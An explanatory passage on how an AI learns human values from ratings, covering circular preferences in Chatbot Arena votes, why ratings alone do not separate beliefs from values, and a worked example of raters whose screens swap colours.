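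Real votes show signs of this problem. In Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, Xing found more circular preferences than chance would produce, which no single set of scores can represent. In a second dataset, on visual comparisons, response times and where people looked gave information about the size of the differences that the choices alone did not.

### What the AI has to know

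The AI needs this extra information because ratings alone don't reveal beliefs. As with the goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same ratings. An AI can ask a rater whether the hand is holding the ball before it asks how well the hand did. It can also record what her screen showed and how long she looked at it. These measures take time, and people don't always report their beliefs correctly, but the answers and recordings give the AI evidence that more ratings wouldn't provide.

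To learn what people value, an AI needs an accurate account of what they believed when they acted or gave their rating. Suppose a rater wants a robot to pick up either the red block or the blue one, and a faulty screen always swaps the colours. If the AI knows about the screen, it can work out which block she wants from a single approval. A second rater's screen shows the right colours nine times in ten, but the AI can't tell when it fails. One approval from him leaves the AI only 90% sure which block he wants. The AI therefore learns more from the first rater, even though she is wrong about the colour every time.
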